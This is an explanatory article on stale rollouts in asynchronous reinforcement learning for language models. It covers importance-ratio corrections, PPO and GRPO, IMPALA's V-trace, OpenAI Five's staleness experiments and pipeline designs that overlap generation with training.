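# Staleness in asynchronous reinforcement learning pipelines for language models

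## What is a stale rollout, and why do training pipelines produce them?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. A grader scores each output, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. After a large language model has learned to predict text in pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning mostly to improve its reasoning, programming and multi-step work with tools. Each complete output used for training is called a rollout. Generating rollouts is slow, so many training systems split the work between two groups of machines. Actors generate rollouts with a copy of the weights, and learners update the weights. The training is asynchronous if the two groups run at the same time without waiting for each other.

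A stale rollout comes from an older version of the model than the one it will train. Asynchronous pipelines produce stale rollouts because, to save time, the learner keeps updating the model while actors are still in the middle of generating them.

### The training loop

In one pass through the training loop, an actor receives a prompt, such as a competition algebra problem, and writes a rollout one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It samples each token from the probabilities the model assigns given the prompt and everything written so far. The rule for assigning those probabilities is the policy, and each learner update produces a new version of it.

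A grader then gives the finished rollout a numerical score, called the reward. For algebra, the grader can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it can be a test suite. A short program can't judge a letter of condolence, so for tasks like that developers use a reward model, a neural network, usually built from a language model, that outputs a score for any answer. To train one, they collect pairs of answers, ask people which of the two is better, and fit the network so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers can also use a model judge, a second language model that scores the rollout against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

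A reward of 1 means little if every attempt at the problem earns 1. The learner therefore works with the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of what the model normally gets on that prompt. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimator of the policy gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

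Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\hat A_t$ is the advantage. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make $a_t$ more probable, and a negative advantage reverses that direction. The learner averages over all $T$ tokens in the batch.

The policy gradient is an average over rollouts, and its derivation assumes that the current weights generated them, because the expected reward depends on how often the current policy would produce each one. Training on rollouts from the current weights is called on-policy, and training on rollouts from an earlier version is called off-policy. Off-policy data contains too many rollouts that the model has become less likely to produce and too few that it has become more likely to produce.

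The standard repair is to reweight. The importance ratio divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the behavior policy, the version that generated it:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the old version of the model gave a token probability 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and the token gets a weight of 1.5. For a single token choice, this correction is exactly right on average. But a few large ratios can dominate a batch. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size, expressed here as a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the batch effectively contributes after reweighting.

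The usual token-by-token correction is also only approximately right for a long rollout. The exact weight for a whole rollout is the product of all its token ratios, which is far too volatile to use. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that token-by-token weighting is a first-order approximation to this product. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, the product is roughly $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, as long as the deviations are tiny. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens that all have a ratio of 1.001, the approximation gives a weight of 11, while the true product is about 22,000. This is a bad case, because real deviations point in both directions and partly cancel, but it explains why the correction needs the policy being trained to be close to the one that generated the rollout.

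Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, keeps them close by clipping the ratio:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta), 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen 20% above its value at generation, and a bad token stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, although a single task made the second average negative.

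PPO normally estimates the advantage with an extra network about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $G$ rewards.

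Suppose four rollouts attempt the algebra problem and only one is correct, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, and every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The rest of the objective is nearly the same as PPO's. The learner cannot compute any advantage in the group until enough of its rollouts have finished, which affects scheduling.

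### Why the synchronous loop leaves machines idle

In a synchronous system, the machines generate a full batch, stop, update the weights, and start again with the new version. This keeps the first update on each batch on-policy, but the whole batch has to wait for its slowest rollout, which can take much longer than most. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on scheduling by length, describes a batch of 512 in which 80% of the samples finish within 3,000 tokens while 5% run to the token limit. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) timed requests on four generation engines over 50 steps. The median request took 5 seconds and the 99th percentile took 86. In one step, the engines that finished early had to wait for a request that took 94 seconds.

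Adding hardware does little to speed up the longest rollouts. A rollout's tokens have to be generated one after another, and for each token the machine has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one rollout as for dozens generated together. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, concludes that extra compute cannot flatten the tail of long rollouts. Assigning work more cleverly does not help much either. When Gholipour and colleagues gave the dispatcher the exact length of every output in advance, the total generation time differed by no more than 0.2% from the ordinary dispatcher's.

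Estimates of how much hardware time is wasted differ, partly because they count different things. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whole training steps on two tasks and several kinds of GPU. The synchronous system lost 13–30% of its GPU-hours to fully idle GPUs and another 2.5–10% to GPUs running too few rollouts to be efficient, and it reached 57–83% of the best possible throughput. Gholipour and colleagues looked only at the generation phase and found engines idle for 17–57% of it. *BubbleSpec* (2026), which also counts half-empty GPUs, puts the figure above 60% of generation time in some cases. A longer tail does not always mean a bigger loss, since the loss also depends on how many other requests are still running near the end. The four-engine workload with the 94-second straggler had the lowest idle share of the six that Gholipour and colleagues compared.

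In a synchronous pipeline, for example, four machines might start a batch together at minute 0. Machine 1 finishes its share at minute 6, machine 2 at minute 9 and machine 3 at minute 15, but machine 4 has a problem that takes until minute 30. By then the first three have been idle for 24, 21 and 15 minutes, which is 60 of the 120 machine-minutes. All four switch to training only after machine 4 finishes, and they start the next batch once they have produced the next version of the weights.

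The same machines can also run asynchronously. Machines 1, 2 and 3 only generate rollouts, and machine 4 only trains. When machine 1 finishes a rollout at minute 6, it puts the rollout in a queue and immediately starts on the next prompt. Whenever the queue holds enough rollouts for a batch, machine 4 trains on them and sends the updated weights to the other machines. If machine 3 gets the 30-minute problem, the other machines don't wait for it, but machine 4 updates the weights several times before that rollout is done.

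Some intermediate designs generate the next batch while the learner trains on the last one, which limits the lag to a step or two. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AReaL* that such a system still can't finish a batch until its longest output is complete. Their system, AReaL, removes the batch boundary and lets every actor generate outputs continuously.

Full asynchrony frees the learner from waiting, but requests can still pile up on one actor while another is idle. In tests on AReaL, Gholipour and colleagues found that the idle share inside the generation pool rose from 17% with no permitted staleness to 22% with one step and 27% with two. This happened because the system admitted more requests at once and left each on the engine where it had started. The result depends on the simple round-robin assignment they used as a baseline, so it is better evidence of a scheduling problem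 than of a flaw in asynchrony itself.

Pipelines can also recover idle time without staleness. Jacob and colleagues noticed that on-policy training needs a barrier only before the weight update. GPUs that have finished generating can compute gradients on completed rollouts while the others run, as long as the system doesn't apply those gradients until the last rollout finishes. Their system stayed on-policy and ran up to 1.36 times as fast as the synchronous baseline. However, it still makes only one update per batch and must wait for the slowest rollout before making it, whereas an asynchronous learner can update without waiting.

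### Counting the lag

The usual definition of staleness comes from OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by subtraction: if version $N$ of the parameters generated a sample and the optimizer is now working on version $M$, then

$$\text{staleness} = M - N$$

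The concept of staleness was needed because a single game could take up to two hours, and a strictly on-policy system could have made only one update in that time.

In an illustrative language-model pipeline, the learner finishes an update every 4 minutes. An actor loads version 0 at minute 0 and starts a rollout on a hard problem that takes 30 minutes. The learner publishes version 1 at minute 4, version 2 at minute 8, and so on, reaching version 7 at minute 28. The rollout arrives at minute 30, while the learner is busy with another batch. At minute 32 the learner has version 8 and picks up the rollout, whose staleness is 8 − 0 = 8. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for the maximum lag in its asynchronous system, which is the longest generation time divided by the time per update, rounded up. Here, 30 / 4 = 7.5, which rounds up to 8. Any further time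 the rollout spends in a queue adds to this lag.

A two-minute rollout in the same pipeline is at most one update old when it arrives. Within a batch, staleness is therefore concentrated in the longest rollouts, which on reasoning tasks will often be attempts at the hardest problems.

In the example, the actor kept version 0 until the rollout ended. Some systems instead load new weights into the actor mid-rollout, which is called an in-flight weight update. The first tokens are then still 8 updates old on arrival, but the last ones are nearly fresh. Because the rollout contains tokens from several policy versions, a single $N$ no longer describes its staleness, and each token needs its own value.

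Papers also measure lag in different units. A "version" in OpenAI Five covered 32 gradient steps, Piché and colleagues count single optimizer steps, and Fu and colleagues count training steps, each of which contains several smaller updates. The weights can therefore move several times as far over a lag of 8 in one paper as over a lag of 8 in another. How far they move also depends on the learning rate.

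### Three version numbers

$N$ and $M$ both refer to the policy, but the grader can also change during training, when developers retrain reward models, rewrite rubrics or fix broken tests. So a complete record of a sample would list the policy version that generated it, the grader version that scored it, and the learner version that uses it.

Suppose the rollout from the example finishes at minute 30 and is immediately scored with version 3 of a rubric. The developers switch to version 4 at minute 31, and the learner picks up the rollout at minute 32. Its policy staleness is 8, and its grader staleness, the number of versions the grader has advanced since scoring it, is 1. The two can vary independently, because even a rollout from the newest policy can have an outdated score, while regrading an old rollout can make its score current. AReaL stores the score in the buffer with the rollout,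 so the reward dates from when the rollout was graded, not when the learner uses it.

The importance ratio doesn't correct for an outdated score, because it compares two probabilities of the same token and doesn't include the reward.

In many experiments, the grader version never changes. Fu and colleagues, for example, used fixed rules for mathematics and unit tests for code. Results from such runs are evidence about policy staleness, but not about the effects of changing the grader.

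### Off-policy data without asynchrony

A synchronous pipeline can produce off-policy data as well, in two ways that are easy to confuse with the lag of an asynchronous one.

Making several updates on one batch produces stale rollouts even in a synchronous system. Suppose the system generates 4,096 rollouts and splits them into four minibatches of 1,024, with one update on each. The first minibatch is on-policy, but by the fourth the learner has changed the weights three times, so those rollouts have a staleness of 3. Piché and colleagues describe ordinary synchronous training this way. Its lag climbs from zero within each batch and then resets, whereas an asynchronous pipeline like theirs, running at a steady pace, has about the same mix of lags in every batch. Making several passes over the *same* rollouts, as the original PPO does, adds a separate problem, overfitting to the reused data.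 Berner and colleagues measured reuse separately from staleness, defining "sample reuse" as the rate at which the optimizers consume samples divided by the rate at which the actors produce them.

The other cause is numerical. Actors usually run software built for fast generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, while learners run software built for training, such as FSDP or Megatron. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that generating token by token and processing a whole sequence in parallel can lead to different orders even with the same low-level code. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, make the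 mismatch worse because a tiny numerical difference can send the token to a different sub-network. The gap in probability is small on average, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports gaps of up to 1.0 for some extreme tokens, meaning that one program assigns the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

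Zheng and colleagues separate this effect from staleness by splitting the importance ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{policy staleness}}$$

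where $\mu$ stands for probabilities from the generation software and $\pi$ for those from the training software. Suppose the actor's software gave a token probability 0.50, the learner's software gives it 0.48 with the same old weights, and 0.60 with the current weights. The full ratio is 1.2, made up of 0.96 for the software and 1.25 for the updates since. To get the middle number, the learner has to run the rollout through the old weights once more, or have saved the result from when it still had them.

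The split matters because the numerical discrepancy stays roughly constant over a run, while the lag grows with each update that the learner makes before the actors get new weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports this difference and tests the same corrections against both factors. One correction, score centering, subtracts an average gradient term at each position. It reached 46.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, the same as on-policy training, when the actors ran in reduced numerical precision, but ended at 12.2% when they kept their initial weights for all 40 training steps. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, the test set was 64 puzzles, and few real pipelines would leave their actors without new weights for that long. Still, the gap is a good reason to find out which kind of off-policy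 data a pipeline produces before choosing a correction.

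## How did IMPALA and OpenAI Five handle actors that lag behind the learner?

Game-playing systems ran into stale data years before language models did. DeepMind's IMPALA (2018) let its actors fall behind the learner and corrected for the lag mathematically. OpenAI Five used PPO without a special correction and kept the lag short instead. Both came after A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a simpler method from 2016 in which workers send gradients instead of data.

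### A3C: workers that send gradients

Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 16 workers as parallel threads on a single machine with no GPU. Each worker repeatedly copied the shared weights, took five actions in its own copy of the game, computed a gradient from those actions, and applied it to the shared weights without waiting for the other workers.

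The five actions are on-policy for the worker's own copy of the weights, but the gradient is old by the time the worker applies it because other workers have since changed the shared weights. If all 16 workers run at the same speed, about 15 other updates land during each cycle. A3C doesn't correct for this, yet it trained stably on Atari games. Averaged over seven games, 16 threads reached a reference score 12.5 times as fast as one thread. The lag did little harm, probably because each update came from only five actions, so 15 updates would not move the policy far.

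A3C plays many games at once to get varied data as well as speed. Consecutive moments of a game look almost the same, and training on them in order is unstable. Earlier systems dealt with this by storing past experience in a replay buffer and sampling from it at random, which makes much of the data old by design. The A3C paper won the 2026 Test of Time Award at ICML, a major machine learning conference. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) credit asynchronous reinforcement learning with a major part in the success of reinforcement learning on language models.

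When the lag grows, a system that sends gradients can apply or discard an outdated one, but can't easily repair it. The gradient was computed at weights that the system has since replaced, and it no longer contains the actions or probabilities used to compute it. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Samsami and Alimadad, 2020) reports that Gorila, an earlier design that spread this kind of training over 130 machines, discarded outdated gradients.

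### IMPALA: actors that send trajectories

In IMPALA (Importance Weighted Actor-Learner Architecture; Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), actors collect experience and a central learner computes the gradients. Each actor loads the latest weights, plays 100 steps, and puts the trajectory in a queue. The trajectory contains the states, actions and rewards, plus the probabilities that the actor's policy assigned to the actions. The learner takes batches of trajectories from the queue and computes the gradient with its own current weights, which may by then be several updates ahead of the actor's. It uses the recorded probabilities to calculate importance ratios that correct for the difference.

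This layout is also fast, since a GPU can process a whole batch of trajectories at once. With 500 CPUs and one GPU, IMPALA processed 250,000 game frames per second, compared with 46,000 to 50,000 for a version of A3C on 200 CPUs. Per CPU, IMPALA was only about twice as fast. But when training one agent on 30 tasks at once, it took about 10 hours to reach the score that A3C approached after seven and a half days.

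### V-trace

IMPALA's correction, V-trace, works mainly through the value function $V(x)$, a learned prediction of the total future reward from state $x$. The learner uses it to compute advantages. To train $V$, the learner needs a target for each state, which it builds from what happened next in the trajectory. But if an old policy produced the trajectory, the rewards reflect how well the old policy plays. V-trace adjusts the target toward what the current policy would earn:

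$$v_s = V(x_s) + \sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1} w_t\,\gamma^{t-s}\,\delta_t$$

$$w_t = c_s\,c_{s+1}\cdots c_{t-1}\,\rho_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

$$\rho_t = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}\right), \qquad c_i = \min\left(\bar c,\ \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\right)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ number the steps, $n$ is the length of the trajectory, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $\mu$ is now the behavior policy. The discount $\gamma$, 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$, which is the reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value that $V$ had predicted. The target is the current estimate plus a weighted sum of the prediction errors from step $s$ onward. No earlier steps contribute to the weight of the first error, so that weight is just $\rho_s$.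 If $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the same and both limits are at least 1, every weight is 1, and the target is the discounted rewards plus the value of the final state.

Both $\rho_t$ and $c_i$ are importance ratios with a cap, but the two caps control different things.

The cap $\bar\rho$ determines what $V$ converges to. The old policy picks an action with probability $\mu$, and V-trace then weights the prediction error by $\min(\bar\rho, \pi/\mu)$. On average, each action therefore counts in proportion to $\min(\bar\rho\mu, \pi)$. Rescaled to add up to 1, these numbers are themselves a policy:

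$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a \mid x) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a \mid x),\ \pi(a \mid x)\big)}{\sum_b \min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(b \mid x),\ \pi(b \mid x)\big)}$$

The value estimate $V$ converges to the value of $\pi_{\bar\rho}$, a policy that depends on the cap $\bar\rho$. With no cap this is the current policy, and with a cap near zero it is close to the old one. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the current one uses 0.4 and 0.6. With $\bar\rho = 1$, $\pi_{\bar\rho}$ takes the smaller of each action's two probabilities, 0.4 and 0.2, and rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. $V$ then estimates the value of a policy that takes the first action two-thirds of the time, although the current policy takes it only 40% of the time. The cap introduces this bias to prevent very large ratios from making the updates too noisy.

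The cap $\bar c$ controls how strongly a prediction error affects the targets of earlier states. The error is multiplied by a product of the $c_i$, which can become very large without a cap. Changing $\bar c$ affects how fast $V$ converges, but not the value function it converges to. The convergence proof assumes that $V$ is stored as a table with one entry per state and that every state is visited infinitely often, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

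The policy itself moves in the direction

$$\rho_s\,\nabla \log \pi(a_s \mid x_s)\,\big(r_s + \gamma v_{s+1} - V(x_s)\big)$$

IMPALA's V-trace policy gradient weights each action's term by a single capped importance ratio, not by a product of ratios over the trajectory. The learner still averages over the states that the old policy visited, so V-trace doesn't correct for the current policy reaching different states.

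### A three-step example

Suppose a game lasts three steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end, with no discounting and both caps set to 1.

| Step | Reward | $V$ | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Capped ratio | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
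| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

It's easiest to work backward. Each target is the state's own value, plus its weighted prediction error, plus $c$ times the amount by which the next state's target exceeds that state's value:

- $v_3 = 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.88$
- $v_2 = 0.6 + 1 \times (-0.2) + 1 \times (0.88 - 0.4) = 0.88$
- $v_1 = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times (0.88 - 0.6) = 0.69$

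Without correction, all three targets would be 1, because the reward was 1. V-trace raises the first state's value only toward 0.69, partly because the current policy is half as likely to take the first action as the old policy was. In the policy update, the first action's advantage is 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38. Multiplying this by the policy ratio of 0.5 gives 0.19, compared with 0.5 without correction.

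Without the caps, the ratio at step 2 would remain 3, and $v_2$ would be 0.6 − 0.6 + 3 × 0.48 = 1.44, which is higher than any return possible in the game.

### How much the correction helped

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with three alternatives on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D first-person games. The first made no correction. The second added a tiny constant (0.000001) to avoid numerical problems when an action's probability gets close to zero, similar to a fix in an earlier system, GA3C. The third applied the capped ratio to the policy update but left the value targets uncorrected. Both caps were 1, which had worked better for $\bar\rho$ than 10 or 100.

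IMPALA tested each method with and without replay. Without replay, the only lag came from the actors. With replay, half of each batch came at random from a buffer of the last 10,000 trajectories, which made the data much more off-policy. Each score averages the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings, and the scores without replay appear before the slash.

| Correction | Water maze | Keys and doors | Laser tag | Finding goals | Collecting fruit |
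|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-trace | 46.8 / 47.1 | 32.9 / 35.8 | 31.3 / 34.5 | 229.2 / 250.8 | 43.8 / 46.9 |
| Ratio on policy update only | 51.8 / 54.7 | 35.9 / 34.4 | 25.4 / 26.4 | 215.8 / 204.8 | 43.7 / 41.6 |
| Tiny constant | 44.2 / 30.4 | 27.3 / 30.2 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 107.7 / 101.5 | 41.5 / 37.6 |
| None | 40.3 / 35.0 | 29.1 / 21.1 | 5.0 / 2.8 | 94.9 / 85.0 | 16.1 / 11.2 |

Even the small lag of the ordinary setup lowered scores sharply on some tasks. Uncorrected training scored 5.0 at laser tag, compared with 31.3 for V-trace, but it scored only about 12% lower than V-trace on keys and doors. Adding replay improved V-trace on all five tasks but made uncorrected training worse on all of them.

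Most of the benefit seems to come from the ratio on the policy update. Without replay, an agent using only that ratio beat full V-trace on two tasks and nearly matched it on a third. Correcting the value targets as well mattered more with replay, where V-trace was ahead on four of the five tasks. A replay buffer differs somewhat from a slow actor because it mixes fresh data with data of many ages. But Espeholt and colleagues also set the lag directly, as a number of updates between actor and learner, and V-trace again tolerated more of it than uncorrected training or the tiny constant did.

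With the correction, IMPALA reached higher final scores than a synchronous variant of A3C on only two of the five tasks, but it had a clearer advantage in throughput.

### OpenAI Five: keeping the lag short

In the first version of OpenAI Five, an actor played an entire game of Dota 2 before sending any data. The data could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old by the time the learner used it, and Berner and colleagues found that the resulting gradients were often "useless or destructive".

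OpenAI Five limited the lag by splitting games into segments. In the final system, an actor sends data after every 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, and then continues the same game. The machines that run the policy load new weights about once a minute, even in the middle of games, which is an early form of in-flight weight update. The target was a staleness between 0 and 1.

To measure the effect of lag, the team added it artificially. Actors held their finished data in a queue before sending it to the learner, so a longer queue meant older data. The team tested queues of length 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and compared how many policy versions each run needed to reach fixed levels of TrueSkill, a rating based on wins and losses. On this scale, a random player rates 0, a simple scripted bot about 105, and the agent that beat the world champions 254.

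Berner and colleagues plot the slowdown at each staleness level but give no table of values. They call the slowdown significant at a staleness of about 8 versions and potentially severe beyond a few versions. This surprised them because they had expected a small learning rate and a huge batch to make the lag harmless. Eight versions took only a few minutes in a project that ran for months, but they amounted to 256 gradient steps.

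In a second experiment, the OpenAI team varied sample reuse by changing the number of actors while keeping the learner the same. They cut the number of actors to a half, a quarter and an eighth, which forced the learner to reuse samples more often, and also tried doubling it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO's repeated passes over a batch produce more learning per sample but make the data increasingly stale, which clipping only partly controls.

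| Actors, relative to baseline | Intended reuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.5 | Slightly better than baseline |
| Same | 1 | Baseline |
| Half to a third | 2–3 | About half the training speed |
| One eighth | 8 (measured: 6.3) | Stalled below a rating of 75 |

Using each sample less than once on average helped because the learner drew samples at random, so even at an average of 1 it used many samples twice and others not at all. But doubling the actors took a lot of compute for a small gain, and the final system aimed to use each sample about once.

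Some of the slowdown in the reuse experiment could come from staleness rather than overfitting. With fewer actors, the learner trained on fewer different games, and the data was probably older too. Each learner GPU kept 4,096 samples in its buffer and drew 120 per step. If the oldest samples leave first, a sample stays for about 34 steps at a reuse of 1 and about 215 steps, or nearly seven versions, at a reuse of 6.3.

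Both experiments also covered only about the first week of training, so they don't show how much lag a nearly finished agent would tolerate. They used an eighth of the batch size of Rerun, a later full-scale run of the finished system. Most settings were run only once, though four repeats of the baseline differed by only about 2 rating points.

A very short lag seems to do little harm to learning. The team ran a fully synchronous version, with a staleness of 0 and no sample reuse, and it learned about as well per update as the asynchronous baseline. However, the baseline reached a rating of 150 almost three times as fast in real time.

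PPO has an additional problem with stale data. Its clip limits how far the policy can move from an old policy. If the old policy is the one that generated the data, the current policy may have already moved much of the permitted distance before the update begins. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) introduces decoupled PPO, which uses one policy for the importance ratio and another for the limit on movement.

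### What carries over to language models

Language-model pipelines kept IMPALA's layout of actors, a queue and a learner, and older data is generally worse for them too. *StaleFlow* (2026) reports that allowing more staleness generally slows or worsens training. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy as the number of updates per round of rollouts rose from 4 to 16, whether it was trained with GRPO or either of two related algorithms.

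The figure of 8 versions doesn't transfer to language models. OpenAI Five started from random weights, and its policy changed quickly in the early period that the experiments covered. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining and uses different learning rates and batch sizes. Researchers therefore had to measure its tolerance for stale data separately, beginning with experiments on asynchronous RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

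Games and language models also differ in their hardware demands. A game actor uses much of its compute to simulate the game and draw frames, often on cheap CPUs. The networks in IMPALA had at most 1.6 million parameters, so an actor could easily fetch new weights every 100 steps. When a language model writes a proof, nearly all the work is running the model, which takes GPUs, and each weight transfer moves billions of parameters. Sending fresh weights therefore takes much more bandwidth and adding actors takes much more compute, which makes it harder to match OpenAI Five's targets of almost no lag and one use per sample.

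Cutting rollouts into pieces is also harder with language models. A Dota 2 game lasts roughly 20,000 steps, similar to the number of tokens in a long reasoning rollout. OpenAI Five could learn from 256 steps at a time because the game gave frequent rewards and a value function estimated the rewards still to come. A mathematics problem usually gives one reward, after the final answer. Without a value function, the learner has no way to score the first 256 tokens alone, so it has to wait for the rollout to end, as the first version of OpenAI Five did.

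V-trace carries reward information back poorly over such long rollouts. With a cap of 1, the weights $c_i$ can shrink a prediction error as it propagates to earlier steps but cannot enlarge it. If every weight is 0.999, about 90% of the error remains after 100 steps, the length of an IMPALA trajectory, but less than 0.005% remains after 10,000 tokens. A surprising reward at the end would barely change the targets for the opening tokens, and the information would have to reach them through the value function over many updates.

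Methods such as GRPO have no value function, so V-trace has no value targets to correct. They can still apply the capped importance ratio to the policy update, which accounted for most of the benefit in IMPALA's tests. However, IMPALA compared its results with a learned value function, while GRPO compares each reward with the average of its group. If the old policy solved a problem 40% of the time and the current one solves it 60% of the time, a group from the old policy will have an average near 0.4. A correct answer will then score further above the average than it would in a group from the current policy, and the importance ratio doesn't change that average.

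## How do language-model pipelines overlap generation with training, and where does lag build up?

Language-model pipelines differ in how much waiting they remove from the training loop. The most conservative designs run the actors and learner at the same time but still generate every rollout with the current weights. In the most aggressive designs, both run almost continuously, and one rollout can contain tokens from dozens of policy versions. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* surveyed 16 open-source libraries and found that they had converged on the same basic layout, with separate groups of GPUs for generation and training and a buffer of rollouts between them.

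| Design | What still waits | How stale the data can get |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a batch | The learner needs the whole batch before it updates, and the actors wait for the update | 0 |
| One-step overlap | The faster side waits for the slower one | 1 batch |
| Bounded queue | Actors wait when the queue is full, the learner when it is empty | Roughly the length of the queue, in batches |
| Continuous generation with an admission limit | The learner waits only for enough finished rollouts | Usually the limit, but more for very slow rollouts |
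| In-flight weight updates | Actors pause only to load weights | Generation time divided by update time for the first tokens, much less for the last |

### Overlap without staleness

*Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) starts each iteration by sending the current weights to every actor. Finished rollouts go into a queue, and the learner accumulates their gradients as they arrive. It updates the weights only after processing the last rollout in the batch, so every rollout comes from the version being updated. The order in which gradients are added doesn't change their sum, so the update is the same as in a synchronous system. Jacob and colleagues' system, described earlier, applies the same principle to GPUs that switch between generation and training.

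A synchronous step takes the generation time plus the training time, while an overlapped step takes about as long as the slower of the two. The speedup is therefore at most

$$\frac{T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}{\max(T_{\text{gen}},\, T_{\text{train}})} \le 2$$

Overlapping generation with training can at most double the speed, and only if both phases take equally long. If generation takes 30 minutes and training takes 10, the maximum speedup is 40/30, or 1.33. In Lu and Luo's tests, overlap made an 8-billion-parameter model train 1.92 times as fast, and a 32-billion-parameter model 1.28 or 1.66 times as fast, depending on the configuration. A small model on eight GPUs trained 2.4 times as fast, but that run also used a different division of GPUs from its synchronous baseline.

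The small model scored 77.6% on grade-school math, about the same as with synchronous training. AReaL scored 68.1% with a staleness limit of 1. Lu and Luo suggest that off-policy data may explain the lower score. However, the two systems use different software, and Fu and colleagues' own tests of AReaL found almost no drop in performance at that limit.

### One-step overlap and bounded queues

To avoid waiting for each update, a pipeline can generate the next batch with the weights it already has. Suppose the actors generate batches 1 and 2 with version 0 of the weights. While they generate batch 2, the learner trains on batch 1 and produces version 1. The actors then generate batch 3 with version 1 while the learner trains version 1 on batch 2, which is one version old. The lag stays at one version for the rest of the run.

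The learner may make several updates per batch, though. If it splits each batch into four minibatches and makes one update on each, it has made four updates by the time it starts on batch 2. The lag then grows from 4 updates on the first minibatch in that batch to 7 on the last.

A bounded queue lets actors get further ahead. In OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, the default queue depth is 1, which gives a lag of about one step, according to its guide *Async Training & Partial Rollout*. If the queue holds three batches, a new batch may have to wait while the learner works through two others. The longer queue keeps the learner supplied during temporary shortages, but every batch in it falls another version behind with each update. The guide recommends raising the depth only if generation is holding up training. It advises against asynchronous training altogether for tasks sensitive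 to off-policy noise, such as those with small models, short rollouts or sparse rewards.

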